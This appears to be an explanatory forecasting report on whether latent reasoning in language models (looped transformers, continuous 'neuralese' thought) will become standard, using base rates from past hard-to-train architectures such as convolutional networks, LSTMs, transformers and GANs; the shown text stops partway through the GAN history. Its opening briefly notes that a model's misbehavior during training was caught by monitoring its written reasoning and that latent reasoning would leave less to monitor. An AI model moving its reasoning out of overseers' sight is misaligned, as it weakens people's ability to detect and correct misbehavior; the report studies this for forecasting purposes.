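# How quickly promising but hard-to-train AI architectures become standard, and what that implies for latent reasoning

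## What is being forecast, and what a base rate is

A neural network's architecture is the fixed plan of which computations it performs and in what order. Training sets the weights, the numbers used in those computations. Researchers have repeatedly designed architectures that looked good on paper or in small experiments but proved hard to train. Learning was unstable, much slower than with the existing design on the hardware of the day, or dependent on a special procedure. Some of these designs became standard, meaning that most new leading models in their field use them and several independent developers build those models. Others survive as components of other designs, and many were never widely adopted.

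This report is about how often hard-to-train AI designs become standard and how long that takes. The question matters in 2026 because of latent reasoning, an idea whose outcome is still unknown. Leading language models do their long reasoning in text that people can read. Latent reasoning would move some or all of that work into the model's internal numbers, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reportedly takes a small step that way. The change would leave less readable reasoning to monitor. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, recounts that OpenAI caught misbehavior in a model during training by monitoring its written reasoning.

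### From layers to written reasoning

A neural network uses layers to turn one list of numbers (a vector) into another. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

The weights start out random. During training, the network makes predictions on a batch of examples, a formula scores the error, and calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce that error. In this procedure, called gradient descent, the training program adjusts all the weights accordingly and moves on to the next batch. To find the adjustment for an early layer, the program works backwards through every later layer, multiplying as it goes, so the signal can shrink or grow enormously. Over 100 layers, a factor of 0.9 per layer leaves about 0.00003 of the signal,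 while a factor of 1.1 multiplies it by almost 14,000. This shrinking and growth causes much of the difficulty in training very deep or looping networks.

Operations within a layer can run in parallel, but the layers have to run one after another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, illustrate this with a toy network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. They allow only operations on at most two numbers at a time. The first hidden layer takes two steps (multiply, then apply the activation function). The second takes four, because adding four products in pairs needs two rounds. The output takes three, for a total of nine sequential steps. In this example, adding a layer increases the total more than doubling the width does. Doubling the width of both hidden layers raises it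 to eleven, while adding a third hidden layer of the original width raises it to thirteen.

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks, which papers often call layers. Each block has an attention part, which lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each vector separately. After the last block, the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This computation is called a forward pass. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs another pass to get the next one.

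In a single pass, information can move from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower blocks to higher ones, but not from a higher block back to a lower one. So a longer prompt gives the model more material to work on in parallel, but hardly any more sequential steps. Information from the higher blocks can reach the lower ones only through the token the model has just written, which enters at the lowest block in the next pass.

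That is why it helps for a model to write out a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before its answer. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, gives the example of finding two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model tries 5 and 5, gets a product of 25, and then tries 3 and 7. Each written token brings another forward pass, which can build on the earlier ones. The safety researcher Fabien Roger counts about 400 large sequential operations in one pass through GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. If GPT-3 writes 1,000 tokens, the sequence can run to about 400,000 operations.

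Making a network wider probably can't always replace the extra steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, an ordinary step-by-step program can efficiently solve some problems that no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve. One such problem is a standard form of planning under uncertainty. These results describe what happens as problems grow, so we can't use them to determine which everyday tasks need a chain of thought. The chain is also not a full record of the computation, since each forward pass does work that never appears in the text.

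### Latent reasoning

*Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, describes this kind of reasoning as proceeding "without emitting intermediate textual steps". One attraction is that each step can pass more information to the next. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, roughly as much as one ordinary number, while the vector the model computes it from holds thousands of numbers. Quanta Magazine (2025) compares the loss to that from digitizing a photograph.

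A looped transformer, one of the two main forms of latent reasoning, sends each token through the same blocks several times before producing any output. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model that Raschka uses as an illustration, has 22 blocks and runs each token through them twice, for a total of 44 block applications. The model still writes tokens one after another, like any other language model.

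The other form changes what happens between forward passes. The system feeds the vector from its final layer straight back in as the next input, with no token in between. Researchers call such a vector a continuous thought. Fifty in a row make one unbroken internal computation fifty forward passes long. People often call long chains of them neuralese.

Both forms increase hidden serial depth, the number of steps that must run one after another between two written tokens. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), looping multiplies the depth of the looped part by the number of loops, and continuous thoughts multiply the depth of a forward pass by the number of hidden steps. Two loops double the depth of the looped part, which an engineer could also do by stacking twice as many ordinary blocks. A model that feeds its vectors back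 throughout a long answer may multiply its depth by thousands.

### The three outcomes

"Will models switch to latent reasoning?" is therefore too vague to forecast. It covers at least three separate events:

1. Looped transformers with a few passes become standard. Most new leading models, from several developers, run each token through shared blocks perhaps two to four times, and they go on writing chains of thought.
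2. Leading models reason through very long hidden chains, of more than 100,000 serial operations without text by Roger's threshold, or more than 10,000 by a stricter one from the researcher Rauno Arike.
3. Latent reasoning replaces the written chain of thought as the main medium of reasoning. Models may still write some text on the way to an answer, but most of the work happens elsewhere.

Roger set his threshold for a prediction-market question about the first AI systems able to speed up AI progress thirtyfold. By his definition, a system "primarily" uses text if it spends at least a million serial operations on an answer and never goes more than 100,000 without passing the information through words or word pieces that at least some people can understand. The text need not accurately describe what the model is doing. He counts only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications, two for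 each attention part and two for each feedforward part.

Arike keeps the scheme but lowers the limit to 10,000, arguing that 100,000 hidden operations would already be a drastic break with current practice. Qwen3-235B, to his knowledge the deepest open transformer released in 2025, performs about 470 in a forward pass. For a model as deep as GPT-3, Arike's limit equals 25 consecutive hidden passes and Roger's equals 250.

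A model with 100 blocks, looped four times, reaches only 1,600 operations, less than a sixth of the stricter limit. The first outcome could therefore happen in full without bringing models any closer than that to the second.

The second and third can also come apart, and Roger's question runs them together. Suppose a model of GPT-3's depth writes 10,000 tokens, about 4 million operations, and somewhere along the way makes a single hidden excursion of 150,000. It fails Roger's test, although less than 4 percent of its work bypassed text. Now suppose instead that a model takes 20 hidden steps, writes a token, discards its internal vectors and starts again from the text. It never exceeds 8,000 operations in one stretch, so it satisfies even Arike, yet only one pass in twenty ends in a word. That looks like the third outcome without the second. (The discarding matters. If later steps could still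 read the old vectors, the hidden chain would simply continue past the token.)

There is a trap in the units. Sheffield and colleagues and Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure circuit depth, which counts every elementary operation on two numbers, as in the nine-step toy network. For a standard transformer with *L* blocks, vectors of length *d* and a text of *S* tokens, Sheffield and colleagues put the depth at roughly

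*L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17),

with the logarithms rounded up. Take 100 blocks, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens. The formula gives 8,600, where Roger's method gives 400. So when Sheffield and colleagues report that no open-source model with a written chain of thought has a depth above 17,000, this does not mean that such models have nearly doubled Arike's limit. The conversion is rough, but 17,000 corresponds to something like 800 of Roger's operations.

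A harder problem is deciding what counts as text. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, drafts a whole block of tokens at once and revises it over many steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts an upper bound on its circuit depth of 608,016 if its intermediate states are unreadable and 23,571 if they are readable, compared with 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary model. The bound is therefore 28.6 or 1.1 times the ordinary model's figure, depending on whether those states are judged readable. Written reasoning that drifts into a private shorthand raises a similar doubt. Sheffield and colleagues still count it as text, provided that the model learned its tokens from human writing and nobody has changed what kind of data they stand for. Arike also distinguishes this drift from neuralese. The drift may be just as bad for anyone trying to monitor a model, but it is a different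 event from the three above and needs its own forecast.

### Inside and outside views

One way to forecast these outcomes is to study latent reasoning itself, including how well the latest experiments went, which obstacles remain, and who is working on them. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called this the internal approach. Their alternative, the external approach, is to treat the case as one of many and look up how the others turned out. The similar past cases are the reference class, and how often or how soon something happened in them is the base rate. The internal approach is better known as the inside view, a name used in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993), and the external approach as the outside view.

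In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman tells the story that made the distinction famous. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, everyone privately estimated how much longer a finished draft would take, and the answers centered on two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, about comparable teams at the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own estimate, which was still in line with the group's. The book took eight years. Kahneman regards the close match with Fox's range as a fluke and says the outside view indicates roughly where the answer lies.

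Fox's reply gave a failure rate and a waiting time for those who succeeded, and the waiting time is badly misleading without the failure rate. With architectures, it is easy to overlook the failures because people mostly remember the designs that took over. A useful base rate here needs both the share of promising designs that became standard and the adoption lag, which is the time from a design's first competitive result to the date it became standard.

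Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, turned the idea into a method for public works. The forecaster picks a class of past projects, establishes the spread of their outcomes, and places the new project within that spread. The method was first used in practice in October 2004, when reviewers of a planned Edinburgh tram line replaced the promoter's cost estimate of about £320 million with £400 million, based on how far earlier rail projects had overrun.

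None of this requires ignoring what is special about a case. Kahneman and Tversky wanted forecasters to make their intuitive estimate as usual and then pull it toward the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average).

Here ρ is the correlation between such intuitive estimates and actual outcomes. The forecast equals the intuitive estimate when ρ = 1 and the class average when ρ = 0. For the fate of neural network architectures, ρ has to be guessed, but it is probably low, so the class average should get a lot of weight.

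Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technologies, because they have few precedents. Kahneman and Tversky's partial remedy was to change the quantity being compared. The costs of development projects in different industries can't sensibly be compared, but their percentage overruns can. Years to adoption may work the same way for architectures. An image classifier and a language model are engineered very differently, but each design has a date of first success and, if it has since become standard, a date when that happened. Even with this measure, a class made up only of earlier attempts at recurrent language models would resemble latent reasoning most closely but have very few members, while a class of every design that was ever hard to train would have plenty, many of them poor guides to latent reasoning.

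## Which past architectures count, and how to date them

The class used here sits between those extremes. It has 16 members, drawn from image recognition, image generation, language and general network design. To get in, an architecture had to meet three conditions:

- Someone published a result in which it matched or beat serious rivals on a public test, even a narrow one.
- Researchers documented that it was hard to train (unstable, slow or dependent on a special procedure).
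- It had advocates who expected it to spread.

The survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022) provides evidence that capsule networks are difficult. It attributes their slowness partly to software frameworks tuned to a small set of standard operations, which don't suit the "voting" between capsules. MLP-Mixers, which process images with plain feedforward layers and no attention, don't meet the difficulty condition because they are built from operations that standard hardware runs well. They are therefore excluded, even though they failed to catch on. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, calls them "surprisingly competitive in research" but notes that nobody uses them in practice.

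The condition about advocates is the most open to interpretation. Gwern also remarks that no one expected diffusion models to take over image generation. They count here because a small group of researchers kept developing them as a serious alternative, but a stricter reading would remove them from the list of winners.

| Architecture | How it works | Why it was hard to train | Status, December 2026 |
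|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | Apply the same small filters across an image | Too slow on large photographs before graphics chips (GPUs) | Became standard, later lost ground to transformers |
| LSTMs | Carry a gated memory from step to step | Steps in a sequence can't run in parallel | Became standard, then gave way to transformers |
| Generative adversarial networks (GANs) | One network makes images, another tries to spot fakes | The contest between the two often broke down | Became standard, then gave way to diffusion |
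| Transformers | Let tokens draw on one another through attention | Could diverge without a slow start to training | Standard |
| Image diffusion models | Turn noise into an image in many small steps | Early versions needed delicate noise settings | Became standard |
| Mixture of experts | Send each token to a few of many subnetworks | Tokens could crowd into a few experts | Standard |
| Capsule networks | Groups of units vote on what an image contains | Voting and routing ran slowly | Not standard |
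| Neural Turing machines | Read from and write to a separate memory | Unstable learning | Not standard |
| Neural ODEs | Replace layers with a continuous process | A numerical solver slowed every training step | Not standard |
| Deep equilibrium models | Repeat a block until its output settles | The repetition could be slow or fail to settle | Not standard |
| Linear attention and state space models | Compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory | Needed special starting values or custom GPU code | Components of some leading models |
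| Learned sparse attention | Choose which earlier tokens to consult | Hard choices give no gradient, and scattered reads are slow | Closest call |
| Kolmogorov-Arnold networks | Learn a function on each connection | Much slower than ordinary layers | Not standard |
| Tokenizer-free models | Read characters or bytes | Sequences become several times longer | Not standard |
| Text diffusion models | Draft many tokens at once, then revise | Needed more training computation for the same quality | Not standard |
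| Ternary-weight models | Restrict weights to −1, 0 and 1 | Rounding blocks the gradient, so training needs a workaround | Not standard |

The first six count as adopted. LSTMs and GANs count even though other architectures later replaced them, because the forecast covers whether latent reasoning will become standard, not how long it would remain so.

### The closest call

The language-model designs are the most likely to change status. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* catalogs models with public specifications. Thirteen of the entries dated October or November 2026 have at least 100 billion weights. All thirteen are mixtures of experts, and three contain linear-attention or state space layers. None is listed as a text diffusion or ternary-weight model. Tokenizer-free models also seem to be absent, since every vocabulary size listed for 2026 is at least 65,536, and a model that reads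 raw bytes needs only 256 symbols and perhaps a few special ones.

Seven of the thirteen, each from a different developer, use learned sparse attention. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes 11 high-performing open-weight models as of September 22, 2026, and six of them use it. By these counts, learned sparse attention is already standard among open models, but reclassifying a single model would overturn either majority. Developers also change course, as the Chinese company MiniMax did when it moved from a mix of linear and ordinary attention to ordinary attention throughout, and then to sparse attention.

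For this reason, an architecture counts as standard only after it has held a majority for a year, and its adoption date is the start of that year. Learned sparse attention can't meet this condition before 2027, so it is a censored case, meaning that its outcome hasn't happened by the time of counting. Without the one-year condition, the split would arguably be seven architectures adopted and nine not.

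### Two start dates and one end date

Each case gets two start dates. The first working version is the earliest published version that someone trained successfully on any task. The first competitive result is the earliest one to match or beat the best existing methods on a test that the field used to compare its leading systems. The two dates differ for GANs. The 2014 paper that introduced them gives the date of the first working version, but Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that it made no claim of superiority over existing methods, so the competitive result has to come from later work.

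The end date is when the architecture became standard, subject to the one-year condition.

Convolutional networks show how much the start date matters. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained one to read handwritten ZIP code digits. In 2012 a convolutional network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's top five guesses missed the right label for 15.3 percent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. By the next year's contest most entrants were using convolutional networks, so the end date is 2013. The lag is 24 years if measured from the first working version, but one year if measured from the first competitive result.

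The 24-year lag includes a long wait for data and hardware. During part of that wait, as Lotfi and colleagues recount, a rival method, the support vector machine, looked stronger on the benchmarks of the day, and the field turned to it. The one-year lag measures only how fast researchers switched after seeing the evidence. Anyone applying these lags to latent reasoning therefore has to decide whether it already has evidence as convincing as that of 2012.

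Even the competitive date is open to argument. By 1998 LeCun's group had shown that convolutional networks were competitive with other methods at reading digits, and counting from then gives 15 years. The class uses 2012 because the end date concerns photographs, and both dates should refer to the same field. But a forecaster in 1998 could reasonably have counted from the digit result.

The strict rule is harder to apply to designs that stalled. Several of them only ever did well on small tests, and would drop out of the calculation if those results didn't count. For a stalled design, then, a good result on a small test is enough to set the start date. This treats stalled and successful designs differently, which is the main reason to also keep the date of the first working version, where the same rule applies to both.

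### Why looped transformers stay out

Looped transformers would meet all three entry conditions, but they can't belong to the class used to forecast them, because counting them as a success or a failure would assume part of the answer. Including them would also change the adoption rate slightly, from 37.5 percent (6 of 16) to 35 percent if they counted as a failure or 41 percent if they counted as a success.

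Including looped transformers would also bias the sample. They are getting attention now partly because they have begun to appear in large models, so they aren't typical of hard-to-train designs. GPT-6 Astra reportedly loops, and Raschka's gallery shows that GLM-5.4, from November 2026, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice. The sample also leaves out continuous thought, since its future is part of the forecast too.

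Deep equilibrium models are closely related to looped models, because they repeat a block until its output settles, with no fixed number of passes. The table still includes them because they were a separate proposal with their own advocates and record. If looping becomes standard, some people will call that a delayed success for deep equilibrium models, so their status is less settled than it appears in the table.

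### What distorts the class

The most obvious problem is that the sample leaves out forgotten designs. Even the ten that fell short are well known, and nobody keeps a full list of architectures that had one good paper and then disappeared. Six out of 16 is therefore probably too high an estimate of how often promising but hard-to-train designs become standard.

The 16 outcomes also aren't independent, because one improvement in hardware or data can help several architectures succeed at once. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, without being better than the alternatives. Convolutional networks, LSTMs and GANs all benefited from the GPUs and large datasets of the 2010s. Similarly, Lotfi and colleagues trace early attempts at neural machine translation to 1997, but the approach became competitive only after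 computing power, data and training methods had improved.

The outcomes also depend on each other because architectures compete. Transformers became standard in language by displacing LSTMs, and state space models now have to beat transformers. When a field has room for only one main design, one candidate's success keeps the others from becoming standard. For these reasons, the 16 cases carry less information than 16 independent trials would.

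Secrecy affects the language-model cases most. Tan and colleagues sensibly mark undisclosed designs as undisclosed instead of guessing, so their counts cover only models with public documentation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish full architectures for their leading models. If one of them used a design long before it appeared in an open model, the recorded end date is too late and the measured lag is too long. Closed labs can also try a design at scale and quietly drop it, which hides failures.

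Estimates of the lag also depend on what counts as one architecture. Gwern observes that the leading mixture-of-experts models of 2025 are barely recognizable as relatives of Switch Transformer, from 2021. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives figures for two later models. Mixtral 8×7B, from 2024, has eight experts per layer and uses two of them for each token, so about 28 percent of its weights are active. Kimi K2, from 2025, has 384 experts per layer and uses eight, so about 3 percent of its weights are active. They count as one architecture in the class because both use a router to pick a few experts for each token. Counting only the newer form with many small experts would give a much shorter lag. Splitting linear attention from state space models would turn one partial success into two. There is no neutral way to make these choices,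 so any estimate from the class should be recalculated with some of them reversed.

### Wider classes

A much larger class would avoid some of these arguments. The best-known figures on how long technologies take to spread come from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

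The economists inferred each adoption date from the shape of the growth in use, which tends to be fast at first and then slower. If growth is slowing faster in one country than in another at the same moment, other things being equal, the first country probably started later. For steam and motor ships in the United States, this method gives an adoption date of 1813, 25 years after the country's first steamboat patent. In a 2008 draft, where the average adoption lag was slightly higher at 47 years, Comin and Hobijn put the median at 35. They also found that, on average, countries took 4.3 fewer years to adopt a technology for every ten years later it was invented.

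*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the work to 31 technologies and 139 countries. The overall average is 41 years, but the averages for single technologies range from two years for 4G mobile networks and six for the internet to 119 for steam and motor ships.

These lags run from a technology's invention to its arrival in a particular country, whereas an architecture's lag ends when most leading developers use it. Ships and electricity also need factories, ports or power lines, while a lab can try a published architecture in its next training run. The biggest drawback is that Fink and colleagues deliberately chose major technologies that had spread widely, so their figures show how long successful technologies took to arrive but not how often technologies failed to spread.

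Research on "sleeping beauties", scientific papers that draw little notice for years and then many citations, does include work that never caught on. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, scored more than 22 million papers. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its year of publication to those in its peak year, then added up how far it fell below the line along the way:

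*B* = Σ (*ℓₜ* − *cₜ*) / max(1, *cₜ*), summed from publication to the peak year,

where *cₜ* is the number of citations in year *t* and *ℓₜ* is the height of the line. A paper with no citations until its tenth year, when it gets 20, scores 90. One that climbs steadily to the same peak scores zero. The scores form a continuous range with no clear gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and many of the sleepers took more than 50 years to become influential. Long sleep is still a bad sign. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, reports from earlier work that the chance of a deeply neglected paper awakening falls rapidly as the sleep gets longer.

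That is a reason for caution about architectures that have gone unused for many years. But citations are a poor measure of use. Ke and colleagues found that the top sleeping beauties often became important in a different discipline, which wouldn't make an architecture standard in its original field. Neural Turing machines drew many citations from early on but never became standard.

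## Architectures that took over once they could be trained

Five of the six adopted architectures replaced their field's main design, some after decades and one after almost no delay. The sixth, mixture of experts, changes one part of a transformer.

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Each filter uses the same few dozen weights at every position, so one that detects an edge in one corner detects it everywhere. By contrast, a single unit in an ordinary layer would need 150,528 weights to take in a 224 × 224-pixel color photograph.

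This efficiency made the design trainable on small images by 1989. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), LeCun, Boser and colleagues trained a network on 7,291 digits of 16 × 16 pixels in three days on a workstation. Their companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), reports a 1 percent error rate when the network could decline to classify about 9 percent of the digits.

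The design then succeeded commercially but did not become standard. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, recalls that by the late 1990s his team's system was reading 10 to 20 percent of US bank checks. Yet researchers had been losing interest in neural networks since the middle of the decade. A typical workstation managed about 10 million operations per second, so even a simple convolutional network could take weeks to train. Few tasks had large labeled datasets, and each group had to write its own software.

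By 2012 the ImageNet contest supplied over a million labeled photographs, and a GPU could perform about a trillion operations per second, 100,000 times as many as the old workstation. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two GPUs to train AlexNet's 60 million weights in under a week. They also changed the activation function. The usual S-shaped function flattens out for large inputs and lets little of the training signal through, so they used the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and has a slope of 1 for positive ones. In their test on small images, a network with ReLUs reached the same training error about six times faster than one with the older function.

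It's hard to divide the credit among GPUs, data and ReLU. GPUs alone weren't enough, since LeCun notes that several groups had already run convolutional networks on them. He adds that computer vision researchers largely ignored the networks' record results on detecting pedestrians and labeling the regions of an image.

Computer vision researchers couldn't ignore AlexNet's ImageNet results in 2012. Its error rate was 15.3 percent with extra training images, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) lists 16.4 percent for the team's entry without them. The runner-up's error rate was 26.2 percent. The winners of 2010 and 2011 had scored 28.2 and 25.8 percent, so the older methods were barely improving. By 2013 most entrants had switched to convolutional networks, and the best entry had an error rate of 11.7 percent. LeCun says the switch was nearly complete within two years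 of AlexNet, so it may have ended in 2014 rather than 2013.

Transformers later challenged convolutional networks in turn. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut each image into patches and fed them to a transformer as if they were words. The transformer did worse than comparable convolutional networks after pretraining on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but better after pretraining on about 300 million. A convolutional filter assumes by design that nearby pixels belong together, which helps when data are scarce and matters less when they are plentiful. But in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), Liu and colleagues modernized a convolutional network and matched a leading vision transformer.

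### LSTMs and the vanishing gradient

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a state from each step to the next. The simplest version has one neuron:

*aₜ* = *w* · tanh(*aₜ₋₁*) + *hₜ*,

where *aₜ* is the state, *w* is a weight, *hₜ* is the new input, and tanh is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. To learn from an early input, the training program needs to know how a small change in the early state would affect a much later one. By the chain rule, that is a product with one factor per step:

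∂*a_T*/∂*a₀* = ∏ *w* · (1 − tanh²(*aₜ₋₁*)), for *t* = 1 to *T*.

With many neurons, each factor becomes a matrix, the Jacobian, which holds the effect of every old state value on every new one. As in a very deep network, the product of these matrices can shrink toward zero or grow extremely large. According to *Recurrent neural networks* (2024), the desire to fix this problem has driven most later development of recurrent designs.

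*Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) showed why tuning *w* to keep the factors near 1 doesn't work. To remember one bit, the neuron needs two resting states, one positive and one negative, and it has to return to the right one after irrelevant inputs disturb it. For it to return, the disturbances must die out. The gradient then shrinks too, because it measures how much of a small disturbance survives.

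Making the neuron's memory firmer also makes it harder to train. With *w* = 1.25, a starting value from one of their experiments, the neuron rests at about 0.89 and each factor is 0.62, so 0.00007 of the signal remains after 20 steps. With *w* = 2, it rests at 1.92 and takes a much bigger disturbance to flip, but each factor falls to 0.17, and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the signal remains after 20 steps.

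Bengio and colleagues proved a general version of this. In their experiments, even the single neuron rarely learned to hold its bit on long sequences. Simulated annealing, a form of random search, did well on all three of their test problems but needed roughly ten times as much training as the other methods.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, changed the neuron. The core of an LSTM cell simply adds to what is already there:

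*sₜ* = *sₜ₋₁* + *iₜ* · *gₜ*.

Here *sₜ* is the stored value, *gₜ* is the candidate new content, and *iₜ* is the input gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that controls how much gets in. Along this path the factor is exactly 1, and 1 multiplied by itself a thousand times is still 1. An output gate controls when the rest of the network sees the stored value. The cell escapes the 1994 result because it has no resting state to pull it back. It simply keeps its value, and the gate is responsible for keeping noise out. On artificial tasks, LSTMs learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart. (Most later versions also have a forget gate, which multiplies the old value by a learned number that can stay close to 1.)

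Gradients could still explode. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) proposed scaling the whole gradient down whenever its length passed a threshold. The remaining problem was speed, since an LSTM can't process a word until it has finished the previous one.

In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) used one LSTM to compress an English sentence into a vector and another to write the French translation from it. A single GPU processed about 1,700 words per second, which was too slow, so they spread each model across eight GPUs and trained for about ten days. Reversing the order of the English words put the beginnings of the two sentences close together and raised the score from 25.9 to 30.6 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of overlap with human translations.

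Five such models combined scored 34.8, against 33.3 for a baseline that translated phrase by phrase. But the best existing system scored 37.0, so this result doesn't meet the strict rule for a competitive date. *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation*, a follow-up by Luong and colleagues later in 2014, meets it by beating the old record by half a point. The lag again depends on the choice of field. LSTMs had already won handwriting recognition contests in 2009, and counting from then would make the lag five years longer.

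Google's production system also needed residual connections. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, found that plain stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers, barely at six and very poorly beyond eight. Residual connections add each layer's input to its output, which gives the gradient an easy route through the depth of the network, much as the LSTM cell does through time. On a sample of simple sentences, human raters found 60 percent fewer errors in the new system's translations than in the phrase-based system's. Android Authority's *Google Translate rolls out better text translations in eight languages* (2016) dates the launch to November 15, 2016. Microsoft and the translation company Systran also introduced recurrent systems that autumn, so 2016 is a reasonable end date.

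### Transformers

Transformers soon replaced LSTMs in translation. In June 2017, seven months after the launch, Vaswani and colleagues, also mostly at Google, introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. Attention connects any two words directly, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through every word between them. During training, a transformer also processes all the positions in a sentence at once, which suits GPUs far better than processing them one at a time. On English-to-German translation, the smaller of their two main models scored 27.3 BLEU with about a seventh of the training computation of Google's LSTM system, which scored 24.6.

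Transformers were nevertheless fragile. Vaswani and colleagues used a warm-up, in which the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) starts near zero and rises:

learning rate = *d*^(−0.5) · min(*n*^(−0.5), *n* · 4000^(−1.5)),

where *d* is the length of the model's vectors and *n* is the number of training steps so far. For *d* = 512, the rate climbs from about 0.0000002 to 0.0007 over the first 4,000 steps and then slowly declines.

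In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020), Xiong and colleagues trained a small German-to-English model without learning-rate warm-up and got a BLEU score of only 8.45, against about 34 with it. They traced the problem to the position of layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size. The original design computes norm(*x* + *F*(*x*)), where *F* is the attention or feedforward part, so every block rescales the running total. This produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, and large early steps then make training unstable. Computing *x* + *F*(norm(*x*)) instead leaves the total unscaled, and with this change Xiong and colleagues could drop the warm-up.

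None of this held transformers back, because the paper that introduced the architecture also included the workaround. The warm-up took only 4,000 of the 100,000 training steps, in a run that lasted 12 hours on eight GPUs. Anyone who copied the published recipe got the benefit at once, though the explanation for why it worked came three years later.

The instability never entirely went away. While training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, Chowdhery and colleagues (2022) saw the error jump on about 20 occasions. Each time, they went back to a copy of the model saved shortly before the jump and skipped a few hundred batches of data. By then transformers were so well established that developers treated such trouble as a routine part of training.

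Both start dates for transformers are 2017. They had become the usual choice in translation by 2018, a lag of one year. For language processing in general, 2019 is a safer date, because OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT, the transformers that led the rest of the field to adopt the architecture, only came out in June and October 2018. LSTMs had taken nearly two decades to reach the top position in translation and held it for about two years.

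### Generative adversarial networks

GANs and diffusion models stretch the word "architecture", since each is partly a way of training and both have often used convolutional networks inside. In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set the two against each other over a single quantity:

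E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))].

*D*(*x*) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a real image *x* is real, *G*(*z*) is the image the generator makes from the random numbers *z*, and E means the average. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this quantity and the generator to lower it.

Gradient descent is good at minimizing one function, but the players in a contest are not minimizing the same one. For example, one player might adjust *x* to lower the product *xy* while the other adjusts *y* to raise it. The balance point is *x* = *y* = 0. If they take simultaneous gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1, the point (*x*, *y*) circles the balance point and gets about half a percent farther from it with each step. After 1,000 steps, it is about 145 times as far away as at the start.

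Another problem arises when the discriminator gets too good. If it gives a generated image a 0.1 percent chance of being real, the generator learns from a slope of only 0.001 (measured at the discriminator's final score, before conversion to a probability). Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to raise log *D*(*G*(*z*)) instead, which gives a slope of 0.999 in the same situation. The generator could also settle on a few convincing images and produce little else, a failure known as mode collapse.

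Researchers developed the fixes piecemeal. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) identified a set of layer types and settings that usually trained stably. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaced the discriminator's probability with a score whose slope stays useful for training even when real and generated images are easy to tell apart. Other researchers limited how sharply the discriminator's output could change with its input.

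*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, which improved the best FID score on ImageNet from 18.6 to 7.4. FID compares statistics of real and generated images, and lower is better. Training was still unstable at full scale and eventually collapsed, so the researchers used a copy of the model from before the collapse.

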